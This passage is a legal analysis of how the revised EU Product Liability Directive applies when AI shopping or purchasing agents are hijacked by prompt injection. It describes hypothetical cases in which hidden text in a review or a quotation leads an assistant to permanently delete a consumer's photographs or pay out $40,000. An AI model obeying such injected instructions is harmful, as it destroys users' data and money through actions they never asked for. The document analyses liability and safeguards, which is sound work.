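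The Directive covers products but not services as such, so a court must first decide which the assistant is. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who uses the software, based on who chooses it, decides when it runs, gives it instructions and checks the results. Here the consumer does the first three, and nobody else is better placed to check the results. The assistant therefore looks like a product, though the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how to distinguish products from services.

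The shop uses its agent to provide a service, but the agent's manufacturer still supplied a product. Anyone injured by a defect in the agent can claim, like a bystander hit by a self-driving taxi. If the shop built the agent for its own use, it may count as the manufacturer under Article 4(10)(c). The Institute bases this on *Veedfald* (2001), in which the Court of Justice applied the old directive to a defective fluid that a hospital service had made for its own operations. The Institute warns that the Court might not extend that ruling to software closely interwoven with a service.

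### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what this consumer happened to expect. Article 7(2) tells courts to consider all the circumstances, including:

- how people will foreseeably use the product;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that are likely to connect to it;
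- any ability to go on learning after its release;
- cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety.

The manufacturer of a shopping assistant can foresee that it will exchange messages with shops' agents and that some of those messages will be hostile. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend the assistant by arguing that it is safe when used alone. A warning in the manual would not be enough either, because under Recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

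It is less clear what the cybersecurity requirements add. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, but *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) leaves open whether prompt injection fits them, calling this "a real question". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats assessing cybersecurity risks as part of an agent provider's product-safety duties in any case.

Liability without fault is also not fully strict, and *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) calls the regime a hybrid. If one bottle in a batch explodes, a court only has to compare it with the manufacturer's specifications. But when every copy of a product has the same flaw, as with a weakness to injection, the court has to decide how the manufacturer should have designed it, which is much like deciding whether the manufacturer was careless.

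### Whether a weakness that every assistant shares is a defect

The assistant's manufacturer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to be immune to injection. No developer knows how to build such an agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof suggests that none ever will. According to Wagner, most American states judge a product's design by a risk-utility test, which weighs costs and benefits much as negligence law does, and Germany's highest civil court has applied it to design defects. A design passes this test if no available measure would have stopped the vandal's text at a reasonable cost. The European Law Institute adds that errors in software are largely unavoidable, so harm caused by a program does not prove that the program was defective.

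The consumer would answer that the Directive protects the safety people are entitled to expect, which may be more than the industry can deliver. The Institute describes one reading under which a court asks only whether the risk exists and whether people can reasonably expect the assistant to be free of it. The court need not consider whether anyone could have built a safer assistant. The Institute urges caution with this reading, but France's highest civil court has taken a similar approach to medicines, refusing to weigh their benefits against their risks.

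That reading could make every assistant on the market defective. This result is more reasonable than it sounds, because a finding of defect obliges the manufacturer to pay for the damage but does not ban the product. Roger Traynor, the California judge whose opinions inspired the 1985 directive, argued that manufacturers can insure against such losses and spread the cost over all their customers. If one user in 10,000 lost €3,000 worth of files each year, full compensation would cost 30 cents per subscriber per year.

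Assistants also vary in how vulnerable they are. In AE Studio's test, one model refused a trick every time, while cheaper models often fell for it. Under Article 7(3), a better product does not by itself make the others defective, but its existence makes it harder to argue that nothing better was possible.

National courts will have to choose between the two approaches until the Court of Justice rules. If an injection is so well disguised that no assistant could have caught it, the manufacturer seems to have the better argument under a risk-utility test, and the consumer under a test of what the public may expect.

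She can avoid the problem by describing the defect as the assistant's power to permanently erase ten years of photographs without asking, which it does not need, whatever it believes. Its manufacturer could have kept deleted files for 30 days, as many ordinary programs do. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 200 gigabytes for that long costs €4, and most deletions are far smaller. The precaution is cheap enough to satisfy a court that weighs costs, and common enough for the public to expect it. She should therefore win under either test.

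### Which losses count as damage

Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of damage. The table shows how Article 6 and the recitals that explain it apply to things a hijacked assistant might do to a consumer.

| What the assistant does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes private photographs | Yes, as destruction of data |
| Deletes files that she also uses for work | No, even if the use is mostly private |
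| Switches off her freezer and ruins the food | Yes, as damage to property |
| Sends her photographs to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |
| Pays €2,000 from her account to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |

If a specialist recovers half of the photographs for €900, the consumer can claim the €900. Any compensation for the sentimental value of the rest depends on national law. If she can restore everything from a back-up for free, Recital 20 suggests that she has no material loss to claim.

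The 1985 directive did not cover lost data and excluded the first €500 of property damage. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) confirms that this threshold will be removed. Small claims like hers will therefore be possible for the first time, though the cost of a lawsuit may still deter people.

### The vandal's part in the damage

The consumer must also show that the defect caused the damage. If the assistant had kept deleted files for 30 days, she could have restored them, so the missing safeguard is a factual cause of her loss. The manufacturer would reply that the vandal was the real cause.

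Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not "reduced or disallowed" when a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The result is close to that of the American scope-of-risk rule, but a court can apply Article 13(1) without first asking whether the third party's act was foreseeable. Foreseeability still matters earlier, when the court decides whether the product was defective.

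A manufacturer could try to avoid liability under Article 13 by arguing that the third party's act broke the chain of causation, but this argument should fail. Article 13 applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage, and the European Law Institute explains that national law still decides what counts as a legal cause. Some countries ask whether the harm was a direct or foreseeable result, so a court could in theory hold that the third party's act, not the defect, caused the damage. However, the Court of Justice does not let national rules on causation undermine the system of liability, and treating every hacker as a break in the chain would leave Recital 55 without effect.

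The manufacturer is in the same position if the shop's staff planted the instruction, because they are also third parties. If the shop's agent devised the instruction itself, there may be no third-party act. This does not help the manufacturer, because it could blame only the other agent's manufacturer, and both companies can be liable at once.

Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse the consumer's compensation because of her own carelessness, and Recital 55 mentions a person who negligently fails to install an update. A court might treat her the same way if she had switched off a confirmation step after being clearly warned of the danger. It is harder to say whether failing to keep a back-up is careless, and courts in different countries may well disagree.

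### How the consumer can prove her case

A consumer cannot easily find out what two companies' agents sent each other, but Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose evidence once the consumer has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes under Article 10(2) that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

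When a consumer asks an assistant about a lamp and it deletes her photographs, that looks like an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could object that the assistant was built to follow instructions in text and did so. But it was supposed to follow the consumer's instructions, and she gave none about her files.

Under Article 10(4), a consumer who faces excessive difficulties in proving a complex case, despite the disclosure of evidence, only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 adds that she need not explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence.

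These rules only partly solve the problem of missing records between agents, because Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case. If the consumer sues just the assistant's manufacturer, the shop does not have to disclose its agent's logs. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties, including software suppliers, to disclose evidence. Third parties can still withhold trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they refuse to disclose evidence.

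### Undiscoverable defects and continuing control

Article 11 lists the defences, which the manufacturer has to prove. The most useful one here seems to be that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. Under Recital 52, a court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone rather than what the manufacturer actually knew.

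The defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. Researchers have published on prompt injection for years, so a manufacturer that knows about the weakness cannot rely on the defence just because it has no remedy. It could argue that the defect was a weakness to one new way of disguising instructions, which nobody had yet described. That argument is plausible for a novel attack, but it does not address the assistant's ability to delete files permanently.

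Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release. Article 11(2) largely removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including when the defect is a missing security update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The maker of an online assistant can update it every day, so it may be liable for an attack discovered after release as soon as an update could prevent it.

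Recital 51 states that the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. Wagner finds this puzzling, because a company that must pay for the damage if it withholds an update effectively has a duty to supply it. He seems right about manufacturers, though a consumer still cannot use the Directive to demand an update before anything goes wrong.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the consumer had herself installed an open-source assistant built by volunteers, she would have no claim against them under the Directive. A company that built the same code into a product for sale would be liable for defects in the code.

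### Recourse between the two manufacturers

If both agents were defective, Article 12(1) makes their manufacturers jointly and severally liable. If a court awards the consumer €3,000 and she collects all of it from the assistant's manufacturer, Article 14 lets that company seek reimbursement from the manufacturer of the shop's agent. National law determines each company's share. If a court assigns a third of the responsibility to the shop's agent, the assistant's manufacturer gets €1,000 back, or nothing if the other company is bankrupt.

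The other company would probably deny that its agent was defective, arguing that the agent merely repeated a review and that a properly designed assistant would have ignored the instruction. The assistant's manufacturer could reply that an agent built to talk to customers' assistants should not pass on hidden instructions from strangers. If the court rejects that argument, the manufacturer has no recourse under Article 14, but it could still pursue the vandal, or a careless shop, under national law.

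The maker of the language model inside the assistant may also be liable. The model is a component, and under Article 8(1)(b) its maker is liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. But under Article 11(1)(f) a component's maker is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. A model maker would rely on this exception if the defect was the assistant's ability to delete files permanently.

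Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product as a component can agree in advance not to seek recourse against that company. This would not help the maker of the shop's agent, because that agent is not a component of the assistant; the two products only exchanged messages. Such agreements cannot reduce what the consumer receives.

### The $40,000 payment

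The buyer in the quotation case cannot use any of these rules, for two reasons. Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, and the buyer is a company. The buyer also lost only money, and Recital 24 excludes "pure economic loss". The European Law Institute's example of such a loss is flawed investment software that reduces someone's assets.

Removing the first obstacle would therefore not be enough. A self-employed mechanic is a natural person, but she could not recover the $40,000 either. Wagner sees no good reason to exclude commercial property from the Directive, but even if legislators had included it, the buyer would still have no claim because the payment did not destroy any property.

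The Directive thus gives strong protection against an agent that destroys things, but none if the agent only gives money away. Theft is an obvious motive for hijacking a purchasing agent, so many victims will need another legal basis for their claims. Article 2(4) leaves claims in contract and claims based on fault to national law.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. At least four had done so by early December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. The fourth is Germany, where parliament voted on the new law on 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Reed Smith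 cites the Lithuanian act by number and date.

Many other countries will probably be late. In the summer, Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Irish government expects to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A person cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so a consumer in a late country might have to depend on older rules that do not cover lost data.

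The national laws will also differ slightly. Finland does not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany does. Finland and Sweden have proposed an easier test for consumers who struggle to prove their case, and a court may have to decide whether the Directive permits this test.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to Wagner, it would have given claimants better access to evidence without creating a new right to sue. It would also have let courts presume fault or causation in some cases, including claims against users of AI systems as well as manufacturers.

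The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because the Parliament and the member states were unlikely to agree. Other claims remain a matter of national law and complex case-by-case analysis, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

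A European buyer that lost $40,000 would therefore have to prove under national law that the seller or the developer was careless, without the presumptions available to the consumer. Wagner doubted that the proposal was urgently needed, and he may be right about consumers with product claims. The buyer has a greater need for it, because the seller holds most of the evidence about how the instruction got into the quotation.
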